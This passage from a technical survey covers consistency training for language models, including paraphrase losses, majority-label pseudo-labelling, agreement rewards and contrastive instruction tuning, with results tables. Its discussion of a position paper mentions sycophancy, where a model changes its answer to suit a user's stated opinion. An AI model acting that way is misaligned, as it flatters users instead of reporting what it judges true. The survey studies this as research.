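When there are more than two plausible answers, the direction also affects the shape of the trained distribution. Forward KL is large when $q$ gives very low probability to any answer that is likely under $p$, which encourages $q$ to cover all the likely answers. Reverse KL is large when $q$ gives high probability to answers that are unlikely under $p$, so $q$ can concentrate on just one of the likely answers. According to *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026), reverse KL tends to make the trained model's distribution more concentrated than its teacher's, unless the teacher's is nearly uniform. These tendencies may be weaker in consistency training, where a single model produces both distributions and could in principle match them exactly.

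### Which wording moves

Because both distributions come from the same weights, a symmetric loss moves both. If "yes" is correct in the example, the loss raises its probability from 0.4 in the second wording but also lowers it from 0.7 in the first. Only the cross-entropy term depends on which answer is correct.

A *stopped gradient* makes the loss one-sided. The training program treats one of the two distributions as a constant, so training moves the other toward it. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for a model that answers questions about images. Its term is $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{perturbed}}\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p_{\text{clean}}))$, averaged over the tokens of the answer, where sg marks the stopped gradient. The loss therefore pushes the distribution for the perturbed prompt toward the one for the clean prompt. Stopping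 the gradient changes the update but not the value of the loss. Answers to the clean prompt can still change, because both prompts use the same weights. This form makes sense if the clean wording usually gets the better answer, which is harder to establish in training without correct answers.

### Early results on factual queries

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) applied a consistency loss to BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks in text. They collected 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. For example, the patterns for the network that broadcast a television series included "Homeland originally aired on ___" and "Homeland premiered on ___".

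For each fact, they added up the KL divergence in both directions over every pair of patterns:

$$\mathcal L_{c}=\sum_{n<m}\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p_n\,\|\,p_m)+\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,p_n)\Big].$$

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of patterns, and a relation with 20 patterns has 190 pairs. They computed the distributions only over plausible answers, such as the names of networks, so that the loss wouldn't act on the rest of the vocabulary. They also kept BERT's original training task of filling in blanks, using sentences built from the same patterns. They trained on three kinds of fact and tested on 25 others.

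| Training | Accuracy | Pairs of patterns that agree | Correct in every pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (BERT-base) | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Language modelling only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Consistency loss only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |
| Both | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Always the most common answer | 24.4% | 100% | 24.4% |

The combination improved all three measures on kinds of fact absent from training, so what the model learned wasn't limited to the three relations it was trained on. But nearly half of the gain in agreement, 2.7 of 5.8 points, also appeared without the consistency loss. Elazar and colleagues also tested the improved model on a more practical task by fine-tuning it on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. It did no better than ordinary BERT on the original questions or on paraphrases of them.

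The model trained with only the consistency loss gave matching answers across paraphrases far more often than any other trained model, but its accuracy was the worst, below that of always giving the most common answer. Elazar and colleagues describe the language-modelling loss as a regulariser that prevents the model from forgetting what it had already learned.

### Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning

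Later work replaced the fill-in-the-blank task with supervised fine-tuning. The best-known version is Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning (PPCL), which Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*. They worked on intent classification and slot filling for requests to voice assistants. For "wake me up at five am this week", intent classification should return "set alarm", and slot filling should label "five am" as a time and "this week" as a date.

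Training starts with five epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on clean requests. The researchers then make an altered version $x_p$ of each clean request $x_c$ and discard it if an automatic similarity score (BERTScore) is below 0.85. There are three kinds of alteration: synonyms, full paraphrases and sound-alikes, which imitate speech-recognition errors, as when "give me more lite" becomes "give mi moore lite". Two more epochs use both versions together, with the loss

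$$\mathcal L=\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(x_c,y_c)+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(x_p,y_p)+\lambda_3\,\frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(p_c^{\,j},\,p_p^{\,j}\big),$$

where $p_c^{\,j}$ and $p_p^{\,j}$ are the next-token distributions at position $j$ of the two answers, and $T$ is the answer length.

The sum over positions works for synonyms and sound-alikes because they replace words one for one. The slot-filling answer has a label for every word of the request, so position $j$ labels corresponding words in both versions. A paraphrase can change the number and order of words, and then the positions in the two answers no longer correspond. For paraphrases, PPCL therefore averages each answer's distributions over all its positions and computes a single divergence between the two averages, $\mathrm{JS}(\bar p_c,\bar p_p)$.

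Averaging the token distributions across positions discards the order of the tokens. Suppose the model predicts "time" then "date" for one answer and "date" then "time" for the other, each token with probability 1. The Jensen–Shannon divergence at each position is 0.693, the maximum, but both averages give each label a probability of 0.5, so the PPCL term is zero. Averaging also hides confidence, because a model that gives each label a probability of 0.5 at both positions has the same average. For answers of equal length, averaging first can never give a larger loss than comparing position by position, because the divergence is convex.

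Averaging is not always necessary for paraphrases. If both wordings have the same target answer, as they do for most questions, the model reads the same preceding answer tokens for both during training, so the positions line up. Sadrieh and Štefánik kept the averaging in their later replication even though the wordings shared a target, and PPCL's advantage did not carry over to new tasks.

Qiang and colleagues measured how much performance fell, in relative terms, when requests were altered, and how much of that drop each kind of training recovered. On paraphrases, for example, LLaMA-7B with ordinary fine-tuning fell from 81.6 to 68.4 in slot filling, a relative drop of 16.1%. PPCL reduced the drop to 6.4%, a recovery of 60%. The table gives recoveries on MASSIVE, a dataset of requests to Amazon's Alexa, with intent classification first and slot filling second.

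| Added to cross-entropy on clean requests | Extra examples | Sound-alikes | Synonyms | Paraphrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jensen–Shannon term only | 3,000–6,000 | 5% / 19% | 13% / 19% | 9% / 6% |
| Cross-entropy on altered requests | 3,000–6,000 | 46% / 55% | 60% / 47% | 31% / 45% |
| Cross-entropy on altered requests | 50,000 | 45% / 51% | 71% / 53% | 57% / 74% |
| Both terms (PPCL) | 3,000–6,000 | 47% / 62% | 73% / 85% | 57% / 60% |

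PPCL beats cross-entropy on the same examples in all six comparisons, by 1 to 38 percentage points, which is evidence that the loss helps. On paraphrases, however, ordinary training on about eight times as many examples matched PPCL for intents and beat it for slots, so a developer who can easily generate more paraphrases might do that instead. The advantage also varies between datasets. Adding the Jensen–Shannon term raised slot recovery from 36% to 77% on paraphrased flight enquiries (ATIS), but only from 29% to 30% on home-assistant commands (SNIPS).

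The Jensen–Shannon term had little effect without cross-entropy on the altered requests. One possible reason is that its gradient is weak when the model is confident in different answers to the original and altered requests, and a fine-tuned model is often confident even when it is wrong. Qiang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Their results probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat. They tuned the three loss weights separately for each dataset and tested on the same kinds of alterations they used in training. They also report the mitigation results only as relative drops, which would shrink if training lowered the score on clean requests.

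### Training only a soft prompt

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, kept the model's weights fixed and trained a *soft prompt*, a short series of vectors placed before every input. These vectors act like extra words but need not correspond to real ones. GPT-4 paraphrased the instructions of about 1,000 training examples for each model. The loss combined cross-entropy with a KL term, weighted 0.8, that measured token by token how much the outputs for the reference instruction and a paraphrase differed.

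They tested Flan-T5-3B and Alpaca-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, and on selected BIG-bench tasks. The table gives accuracy with new instructions that graduate students in language processing wrote.

| Training | Flan-T5, MMLU | Flan-T5, BIG-bench | Alpaca, MMLU | Alpaca, BIG-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.5% | 51.9% | 39.7% | 42.9% |
| All weights, cross-entropy | 40.1% | 42.3% | 39.1% | 42.1% |
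| All weights, with KL term | 43.6% | 43.1% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Soft prompt, cross-entropy | 47.6% | 52.1% | 40.0% | 43.0% |
| Soft prompt, with KL term | 47.9% | 53.7% | 41.8% | 46.6% |

The KL term improved accuracy by 0.3 to 3.6 points in all eight comparisons on the same data. Most of the gains are small, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The table shows average accuracy, not agreement on individual questions.

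Training all the weights lowered Flan-T5's MMLU score by more than seven points. The likely causes include the small training set and the learning rate. The only rate listed for the experiment is $5\times10^{-4}$, which is reasonable for a soft prompt but high for updating every weight. These results are therefore weak evidence that consistency training needs a frozen model.

### Collapse to a constant answer

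A model that always answers "yes" has a consistency loss of zero because rewording a question never changes its answer, but it is right only half the time on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions. This solution is called *collapse*. Under a pure consistency loss, it scores as well as a perfect model, and it is easier to learn because the model can ignore the question.

Changing the form of the loss does not rule out a constant output, because all the divergences described here are zero when the two distributions are identical. A stopped gradient does not rule it out in principle either. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) proves, for a related loss on image representations, that a constant output reaches the lowest possible value with or without a stopped gradient. In practice, the stopped gradient can still steer training away from collapse,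 but a low loss is not evidence that it has done so.

*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) reports this failure in MedGemma-4B when it answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For one image, the model clearly favoured "yes" when asked "Is there pleural effusion?" but slightly favoured "no" when asked "Is pleural fluid present?"

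They first trained it with only a symmetric KL loss between the answers to two wordings. Within one epoch the model was answering "yes" to every question regardless of the image, and accuracy fell from 84% to about 50%. They then added cross-entropy on both wordings:

$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\Big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')+\mathrm{KL}(p'\,\|\,p)\Big]+\lambda\Big[-\ln p(y)-\ln p'(y)\Big],$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the two wordings, $y$ is the correct answer and $\lambda=1$. A constant answer now costs a great deal on every question where it is wrong. After three epochs on 500 pairs of wordings, the model answered "yes" to 76 of the 158 test questions and "no" to 82, close to the true split of 79 each.

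On those questions, which were about X-rays from a Boston hospital (MIMIC-CXR), the share of answers that changed with the wording fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, and the average change in the log odds of "yes" fell from 1.63 to 0.33. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions. On 250 questions about X-rays from a Spanish hospital (PadChest), which were not in the training data, the share of changed answers fell from 13.6% to 7.8% and accuracy rose from 66.4% to 69.4%. The exact size of these two improvements is uncertain, because neither 7.8% nor 69.4% of 250 questions is a whole number.

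The study shows that adding cross-entropy makes the consistency loss work, but it doesn't show that the combination is better than cross-entropy alone. It had no control trained only on cross-entropy, which would amount to ordinary training on two wordings. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that giving cross-entropy more weight in preliminary runs led to smaller gains in consistency, which suggests that the consistency loss contributed, but they give no numbers.

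They added LoRA only to layers 15 to 19 of the 34-layer language model, so the number of trainable parameters was about 0.1% of the full model's. They chose these layers after analysing the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a hidden state into many separate features. One feature at layer 17 was inactive for the first pleural question and strongly active for the second. Cancelling this difference restored the answer "yes", though it recovered only 28% of the shift in log odds. LoRA worked better in layers 0 to 10, however. On 355 validation questions, the average change in log odds fell from 1.87 to 0.26 with LoRA in those layers, compared with 0.38 in layers 15 to 19 and 0.70 in layers 25 to 33. Changing the early layers may prevent the difference between wordings from developing.

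Applying LoRA to all 34 layers did equally well on this measure, at 0.34, but *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), a larger benchmark of reworded X-ray questions, showed that it could reduce accuracy. On the Boston images, the all-layer version changed its answers for the fewest paraphrases, 3.3%, compared with 4.2% for the version in layers 15 to 19 and 6.7% for the original model. But on the Spanish images it was only 40.0% accurate, compared with 82.1% for the version in layers 15 to 19 and 59.0% for the original.

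A model can also be consistent because its answers depend little on the image, a partial form of collapse that accuracy may not reveal. Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays with blank grey images and asked the same questions. MedGemma-27B, which had changed its answer to 9.4% of questions when they were reworded, gave the same answer without the X-ray 85.0% of the time. The smaller MedGemma-4B was less consistent, changing its answer to 18.2% of reworded questions, but it kept only 66.4% of its answers without the X-ray.

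## What should the answers to different wordings be pulled towards?

When the training data include correct answers, cross-entropy determines which of two conflicting answers should change. Most user questions don't come with a correct answer supplied, and an open-ended request may have more than one good answer. A developer who still wants the wordings to agree has to take the target from the model itself. An answer that the model produces and then trains on is called a *pseudo-label*.

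Suppose a yes-or-no question has five wordings, for which the model gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. One target is the average, 0.56. Another is the average of the most confident wordings on the majority side, which is 0.85 for the top two. A third is 1, which treats the majority answer, "yes", as certain. The table shows what would happen if training moved all five probabilities exactly to each target. "Agreement" is the chance that sampled answers to two different wordings match.

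| Target | Probability of "yes" | Agreement | Chance of a right answer if "yes" is correct | Chance of a right answer if "no" is correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 0.1 to 0.9 | 46% | 56% | 44% |
| Average of all five | 0.56 | 51% | 56% | 44% |
| Average of the two most confident "yes" wordings | 0.85 | 75% | 85% | 15% |
| Majority answer | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

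With greedy decoding, a model trained towards any of the three targets answers "yes" to all five wordings. If the correct answer is "no", training has turned two right answers into wrong ones, and the targets differ only in how much probability the model gives the wrong answer. The average does the least harm when the majority is wrong, but it barely raises agreement between sampled answers. It also leaves the probabilities of "yes" and "no" so close that a new wording could easily flip the greedy answer.

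The average and the majority can give different answers. If the probabilities of "yes" for five wordings of a yes/no question are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, most wordings produce "yes", but the average is 0.4, which gives "no".

Trusting the majority makes sense if the model is usually right and its errors are scattered. If each of five wordings had an independent 70% chance of getting a right answer, the majority would be right 84% of the time. If that chance were 40%, the majority would be right only 32% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because the same weights produce every answer, so the majority improves on a single wording by less than these figures suggest.

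### Swarm distillation

Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, used the model's answer to each wording as a target for the others. They called the method swarm distillation, after the practice of training one model to imitate another, which is known as distillation. For an unlabelled example, the training program picks two templates $i$ and $j$, samples an answer $\hat y$ from the model's distribution under template $i$, and trains the model to give that answer under template $j$:

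$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E_{i,j}\;\mathbb E_{\hat y\sim \mathrm{sg}(p_i)}\big[\ln p_j(\hat y)\big],$$

where sg marks the stopped gradient. The program translates the answer into the second template's labels, so "positive" under one template can become "good" under another.

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, show that this amounts to pulling every wording towards the average. For $K$ wordings whose distributions $p_i$ serve as fixed targets, with average $\bar p$,

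$$\frac1K\sum_{i}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,p_j)=\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p_j)+\frac1K\sum_i\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p).$$

The last term does not depend on $p_j$, the distribution being trained, so only the distance to the average affects the gradient. In the example, the probability under every wording moves towards the average of 0.56, although this average shifts as the weights change.

Because swarm distillation uses no correct answers, it risks collapse. Zhou and colleagues limited the risk by training only small LoRA matrices and by stopping before collapse set in. To decide when to stop, they used Fleiss' kappa, which compares the pairwise agreement $A$ with the agreement $A_e$ that would arise if answers were drawn at random in their overall proportions:

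$$\kappa=\frac{A-A_e}{1-A_e}.$$

If 95% of pairs agree, kappa is 0.90 when the answers are half "yes" and half "no" ($A_e = 0.5$), but only 0.47 when 95% of all answers are "yes" ($A_e = 0.905$).

They tested the method on T0-3B, a model trained on many prompted tasks, using 11 classification datasets from tasks it had not seen. With the model's predictions averaged over all templates, accuracy rose on nine datasets. The largest gain, from 64.6% to 75.2%, was on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. RTE was also the dataset whose labels they had used to tune the training settings. A control in which each template learned only from its own answers reached 64.9%, so the gain on RTE came from combining templates. On the two datasets where they varied the number of unlabelled examples, ten were enough for a clear improvement.

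Agreement and accuracy did not always rise together. Average kappa rose from 0.384 to 0.440, but kappa fell on two of the datasets where accuracy rose by about four points. On WSC, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, kappa rose from 0.255 to 0.462 while accuracy fell from 69.2% to 58.3%. Zhou and colleagues found that an earlier checkpoint would have improved accuracy on WSC, but identifying that checkpoint requires labelled examples.

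Cao and colleagues adapted swarm distillation to open-ended requests. They trained the Llama-2 chat models on 10,000 prompts with paraphrases and measured win rates on RobustAlpacaEval.

| Model | Average over wordings | Worst wording | Best wording | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 19.5 → 19.3 | 5.4 → 3.9 | 43.5 → 40.3 | 13.3 → 12.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 24.0 → 22.1 | 4.8 → 6.0 | 52.1 → 47.8 | 16.3 → 14.3 |
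| Llama-2-70B | 29.2 → 26.4 | 9.4 → 8.0 | 54.9 → 50.2 | 15.6 → 14.8 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the method makes performance more consistent but worse overall. Consistency here means a smaller spread of scores across wordings, not a closer match between answers. The spread shrank mostly because scores with the best wordings fell, and in two of the three models the score with the worst wording fell too. Cao and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted to their own outputs, which may be poorer than their original training data.

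### Flip-Flop Consistency

Hejabi and colleagues replace the average with a target taken from the majority. Their method handles each unlabelled example as follows:

1. Score every possible label under every template and note the most probable one. If no label wins under more than half of the templates, skip the example.
2. Treat the majority label as correct and apply cross-entropy to it under all the templates. They call this term consensus cross-entropy.
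3. Rank the templates that produced the majority label by confidence, which is the gap in log-likelihood between that label and the next best. The top few, between two and seven depending on the dataset, form the confident group $T$. All the others form the group $S$, which includes both the dissenting templates and the less confident ones that favoured the majority label.
4. Pull the distributions in $S$ towards the average of the confident group, and pull the members of $T$ towards each other.

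The complete loss for such an example is

$$\mathcal L=\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}(\text{majority label})+\beta\,\mathrm{JS}(T)+\frac{w}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathrm{KL}(p_s\,\|\,\bar p_T),$$

where $\mathrm{JS}(T)$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence extended to the whole group, and the weight $w$ grows with the gap in log-likelihood between the two groups. If all the templates already agree with high confidence, they all go into $T$ and the KL term disappears.

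In the five-wording example with a confident group of two, $\bar p_T$ is 0.85, and the KL term pulls the other three wordings towards that value. The cross-entropy term pulls all five more strongly towards 1. For the wording with a probability of 0.1, cross-entropy adds 0.18 to the gradient when $\lambda=1$, and the KL term adds about 0.035 when $w=0.3$. When training Qwen, the researchers capped $w$ at 0.35 or less for ten of the 11 datasets.

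They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the same 11 datasets as Zhou, with 4 to 15 templates each. The table gives averages over the datasets. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a model's positive answers that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds.

| Training | Pairwise agreement | Mean F1 | Standard deviation of F1 across templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.9% | 47.5 | 10.0 |
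| Swarm distillation | 66.5% | 48.9 | 9.6 |
| Consensus cross-entropy only | 78.5% | 55.9 | 7.0 |
| Full method | 78.5% | 56.5 | 6.7 |

The full Flip-Flop Consistency method raised agreement by 11.62 points and F1 by 8.94, while swarm distillation changed little. Nearly all of the improvement came from consensus cross-entropy. The divergence terms added 0.6 points of F1 and nothing to average agreement, although they raised agreement on HellaSwag from 72.4% to 77.0%. In practice, then, the method is mostly fine-tuning on many wordings, using the majority answer as the target instead of the correct one. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the full method raised agreement by 14.2 points and F1 by 8.0.

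The method's success depends on the quality of the majority labels. Before training, Qwen's answers had a strict majority for 93.9% of validation examples, and the majority labels had an F1 of 93 on COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Their F1 was 1.2 on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. This was probably because the majority answer was almost always "no". After training, Qwen's agreement on WiC rose by 2.0 points and its F1 fell by 1.5. Llama's agreement on WiC rose from 59.5% to 65.1%, while its F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8.

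Models sometimes did well despite being trained on poor labels. On HellaSwag, the majority labels scored only 38, but training on them raised Qwen's F1 from 35 to 70, possibly because wrong labels spread over several options partly cancel out, while right ones reinforce each other.

Three features of the experiment make the results look better than a developer without labels should expect. Hejabi and colleagues chose the final checkpoint by its F1 on labelled validation data, which would tend to stop training before wrong majority labels did much harm. They also used different loss weights for most datasets. Finally, they scored answers by log-likelihood. Hua and colleagues found that this can greatly exaggerate sensitivity to templates, so part of the gain may come from the model learning which answer strings to expect.

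They also tested whether the benefits carry over to other tasks by training on each of eight datasets in turn and testing on the other ten, giving 80 pairs. F1 rose in 74 pairs, agreement rose in 64 and variation across templates fell in 66, with average gains of 7.6 points in F1 and 7.5 in agreement. The benefits transferred better than Sadrieh found with ordinary multi-template training, though all 11 datasets are English classification tasks with similar kinds of template.

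To test on unseen templates, they trained on the first five or ten templates of a dataset and tested on the last five. Results generally improved with more training templates. On the hardest version of ANLI, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, performance dipped slightly with ten training templates. It improved with all 15, but those included the test templates.

### Free-form answers

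A majority answer is hard to define for free-form text, because two good summaries are seldom worded the same way. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024) therefore score each answer separately. The first stage of their training is ordinary fine-tuning on paraphrased instructions.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model answers the same input under ten paraphrased instructions and then grades its own answers. An answer of the wrong type, such as a summary where the task asked for a label, scores 0. An answer of the right type scores 1 if it is incorrect and 2 if it is correct. The training program pairs each answer that scored 2 with every lower-scoring one and applies a ranking loss,

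$$\mathcal L_{\text{rank}}=\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\;\ell_i-\ell_j),$$

where $r$ is an answer's score and $\ell$ its log probability. The loss is positive while the worse answer is more probable than the better one, and zero once the order is right. The objective also includes cross-entropy on the highest-scoring answer.

Zhao and colleagues describe the scores as self-rewards, but the grading prompt includes the reference answer from the dataset, so the method still needs labels. The loss doesn't measure whether answers agree, so they become more alike only because training favours the correct ones under every wording.

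The table shows the share of answer pairs that GPT-4 judged consistent, on 56 tasks held out from training with ten paraphrased instructions each.

| Model | Original | Fine-tuning, one wording | Fine-tuning, paraphrases | With ranking stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.649 | 0.709 | 0.775 | 0.830 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.827 | 0.839 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.574 | 0.770 | 0.792 | 0.811 |
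| Llama-2-13B | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.759 | 0.810 |

The ranking stage raised every model's score by 0.01 to 0.05, and overlap with the reference answers also increased. However, this stage included three more epochs on the same data, and no control received the extra training without the ranking loss. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that Vicuna-13B overtook GPT-4, which scored 0.830, but the margin is small and GPT-4 had no comparable fine-tuning on these tasks.

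The grader's quality mattered. With the original Vicuna-13B as the grader instead of the fine-tuned version, the ranking stage lowered the model's overlap with the references (ROUGE-L) from 0.401 to 0.388.

### Rewarding agreement directly

Reinforcement learning can optimise agreement itself, even though agreement provides no gradient for an ordinary loss. The model samples several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. The score can therefore be any function of the text. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), normalises each answer's score using the mean and standard deviation of the scores in a group of sampled answers.

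*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), from Capital One and the University of Maryland, uses GRPO to train models that answer questions from retrieved documents. The model samples $g$ answers to each of $n$ paraphrases, and answer $j$ to paraphrase $i$ earns its average similarity to the answers for the other paraphrases:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{1}{(n-1)g}\sum_{u\neq i}\sum_{m=1}^{g}\mathrm{sim}(o_{ij},\,o_{um}).$$

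In the five-wording example, if identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different ones 0, answering "yes" to the last wording earns an average reward of 0.675 and answering "no" earns 0.325. The expected reward is highest when the model is certain to give the same answer to every wording. An agreement reward therefore pushes the model towards one answer, which makes it more like the majority label than the average.

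The researchers measured similarity with BLEU, which counts shared words and phrases. With six paraphrases and four answers to each, comparing every answer with all those for the other paraphrases takes 480 comparisons, so they compared each answer with only three others. For long answers, they used no correct answers and relied on a small KL penalty to keep the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of open-ended questions, ELI5 and Natural Questions. A larger language model judged both measures.

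| Training | ELI5, accuracy | ELI5, consistency | Natural Questions, accuracy | Natural Questions, consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 74.0% | 62.8% | 61.0% | 53.2% |
| Fine-tuning on paraphrases with reference answers | 51.0% | 40.8% | 22.0% | 36.2% |
| Consistency alignment | 58.1% | 49.0% | 53.0% | 52.1% |
| Agreement reward | 78.0% | 72.7% | 59.0% | 59.3% |

The agreement reward improved consistency by 6 to 10 points with little or no loss of accuracy. Zhao's consistency alignment made the model worse on all four measures, as did plain fine-tuning on the reference answers. The researchers blame rigid supervision, which works poorly for questions with many good answers. But they adapted consistency alignment to retrieval themselves, so the method may not have performed at its best.

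They separated the effects of agreement and correctness on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Rewarding accuracy alone gave 54.0% exactly correct answers and 75.0% consistency. Rewarding agreement alone gave 51.5% and 79.0%, and rewarding both gave 60.0% and 81.8%. This is some of the better evidence that adding an explicit agreement term improves on training for correct answers alone, though it covers only one model and one dataset.

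An agreement reward has to compare what the answers contain. In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) instead reward a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for giving answers with similar entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. They report less variability in job and investment recommendations. But opposite answers can have equal entropy, as the answers to the first and last wordings do in the five-wording example. Some of their test prompts also differ in more than phrasing, as when one adds "I am a boy" and the other "I am a girl".

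*LenGuard-GPC* (2026) uses the model's token probabilities under a better prompt as the target. During reinforcement learning on spatial reasoning, the model samples answers only from the standard prompt, and part of the reward depends on how far its token probabilities under that prompt differ from those under a guided version. The guided prompt is not a paraphrase, because it gives extra help, but the same idea could apply wherever a developer knows which wording works best.

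### The case for optimising self-consistency

In *Position*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should optimise for consistency in general. They reason that supervised fine-tuning and ordinary reinforcement learning evaluate each answer separately, while many failures are visible only when someone compares answers. These failures include paraphrase sensitivity and sycophancy, where a model changes its answer to suit the user's stated opinion.

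They describe all such requirements with a function $\phi$ that scores a set of prompts and answers together. For two prompts,

$$\phi(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)=\mathbf 1\big[R(x_1,x_2)\Rightarrow S(y_1,y_2)\big]-1,$$

which is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. For paraphrases, $R$ says that the prompts are equivalent and $S$ that the answers are. For two statements that contradict each other, $S$ can require the model to accept one and reject the other. Developers can add the expected value of $\phi$ to an ordinary training objective, which covers both consistency losses and agreement rewards, or use it at run time to reject inconsistent answers.

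Pres and colleagues give two main reasons to expect this to work. First, checking whether two answers agree is usually easier than writing a correct one, so language models can supply much of the training signal. Second, training on some forms of consistency might improve others, just as instruction tuning taught models to follow kinds of instructions they had not seen. The second reason is a conjecture, which the paper supports by reinterpreting earlier work rather than with new experiments.

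The most serious objection is that a model can give the same wrong answer to every wording. In Zhou's result on WSC and Llama's result on WiC, agreement rose as performance fell. Training for agreement can also remove a useful warning. Before training, a user who rephrased the question in the example would probably notice that the model was unsure. After training on the majority answer, every wording would get the same confident reply, whether or not it was correct.

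Pres and colleagues accept part of this, warning that a model could avoid contradictions by giving overly cautious answers and that consistency training can amplify sycophancy. They recommend combining it with an objective that rewards helpful, specific answers, or limiting how far the model can drift from its earlier behaviour. Limiting drift doesn't correct a mistake the model already makes for most wordings of a question. Correcting it takes information from outside the model, such as a labelled answer or a retrieved document.

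## What does contrastive instruction tuning add?

The losses described so far compare a model's answers. Contrastive methods usually compare its hidden states, since two wordings that produce the same vector also produce the same answer. The simplest approach, penalising the distance between the vectors for two wordings of a request, allows collapse just as a pure consistency loss does, because the model can produce the same vector for every request. Adding cross-entropy prevents complete collapse, but the vectors for different requests could still move closer together along with those for different wordings of the same request.

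A contrastive loss counters this drift by also comparing the original request with different requests. It pulls the original towards its paraphrase, the *positive*, and pushes it away from the different requests, the *negatives*. To lower the loss, the model has to place a request closer to its paraphrase than to a different request.

Before contrastive tuning, a language model's hidden states often reflect the format of a prompt more than its content. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, measured the cosine similarity of hidden states, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Their prompts described situations in a text game about household tasks. In Flan-T5-780M, before any training on the game, different situations in the same prompt format had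 an average similarity of 0.998, while the same situation in two different formats had a similarity of 0.469.

### Positives and negatives

*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoIN, the best-known method of this kind. CoIN treats each training example as an instruction, an input and an answer. The table shows how the method would pair an invented example.

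| Role | Instruction | Input | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Is this sentence grammatical? | The cat sat down. | yes |
| Positive | Does the text below follow the rules of English grammar? | The cat sat down. | yes |
| Hard negative | Is this sentence grammatical? | Cat the down sat. | no |
| Negative from another task | Does this review praise the film? | Two dull hours. | no |

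The positive example has a paraphrased instruction with the same input and answer, while the hard negative has the same instruction with a different input and answer. The hard negative's text therefore resembles the original more than the positive's does, so the loss penalizes a model that groups prompts by their surface wording.

Yan and colleagues also tried negatives from other tasks. The contrastive loss quickly became small, and robustness improved only slightly, though they don't report figures for this comparison. They explain the result by citing earlier findings that language models already give quite dissimilar vectors to examples from different tasks, whereas examples from the same task are harder to separate.

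Yan and colleagues took their training data from FLAN, a collection of public datasets rewritten as instructions, with ten hand-written templates for each dataset. They used about 52,000 entries from 25 datasets with fixed answer options. To make a positive example, they swapped the entry's template for another from the same dataset, so they did not need a language model to write paraphrases or a second one to check them. When Sadrieh reimplemented the method, he added a second negative example that differs from the original in both template and input.

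### The loss and its weight

Let $h$ be the vector for the original, $h^+$ the vector for the positive and $h_j^-$ the vector for negative $j$. CoIN takes each vector from the final token of the whole sequence, answer included. With sim for cosine similarity and a temperature $\tau$, the loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ctr}}=-\ln\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h_j^-)/\tau}}.$$

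This is cross-entropy for the task of picking the positive out of a line-up, with the similarities as scores. Suppose the original has a similarity of 0.8 to the positive and of 0.7 and 0.6 to two negatives. At $\tau=0.05$, the scores are 16, 14 and 12, and the loss is

$$\ln\left(1+e^{-2}+e^{-4}\right)\approx0.14.$$

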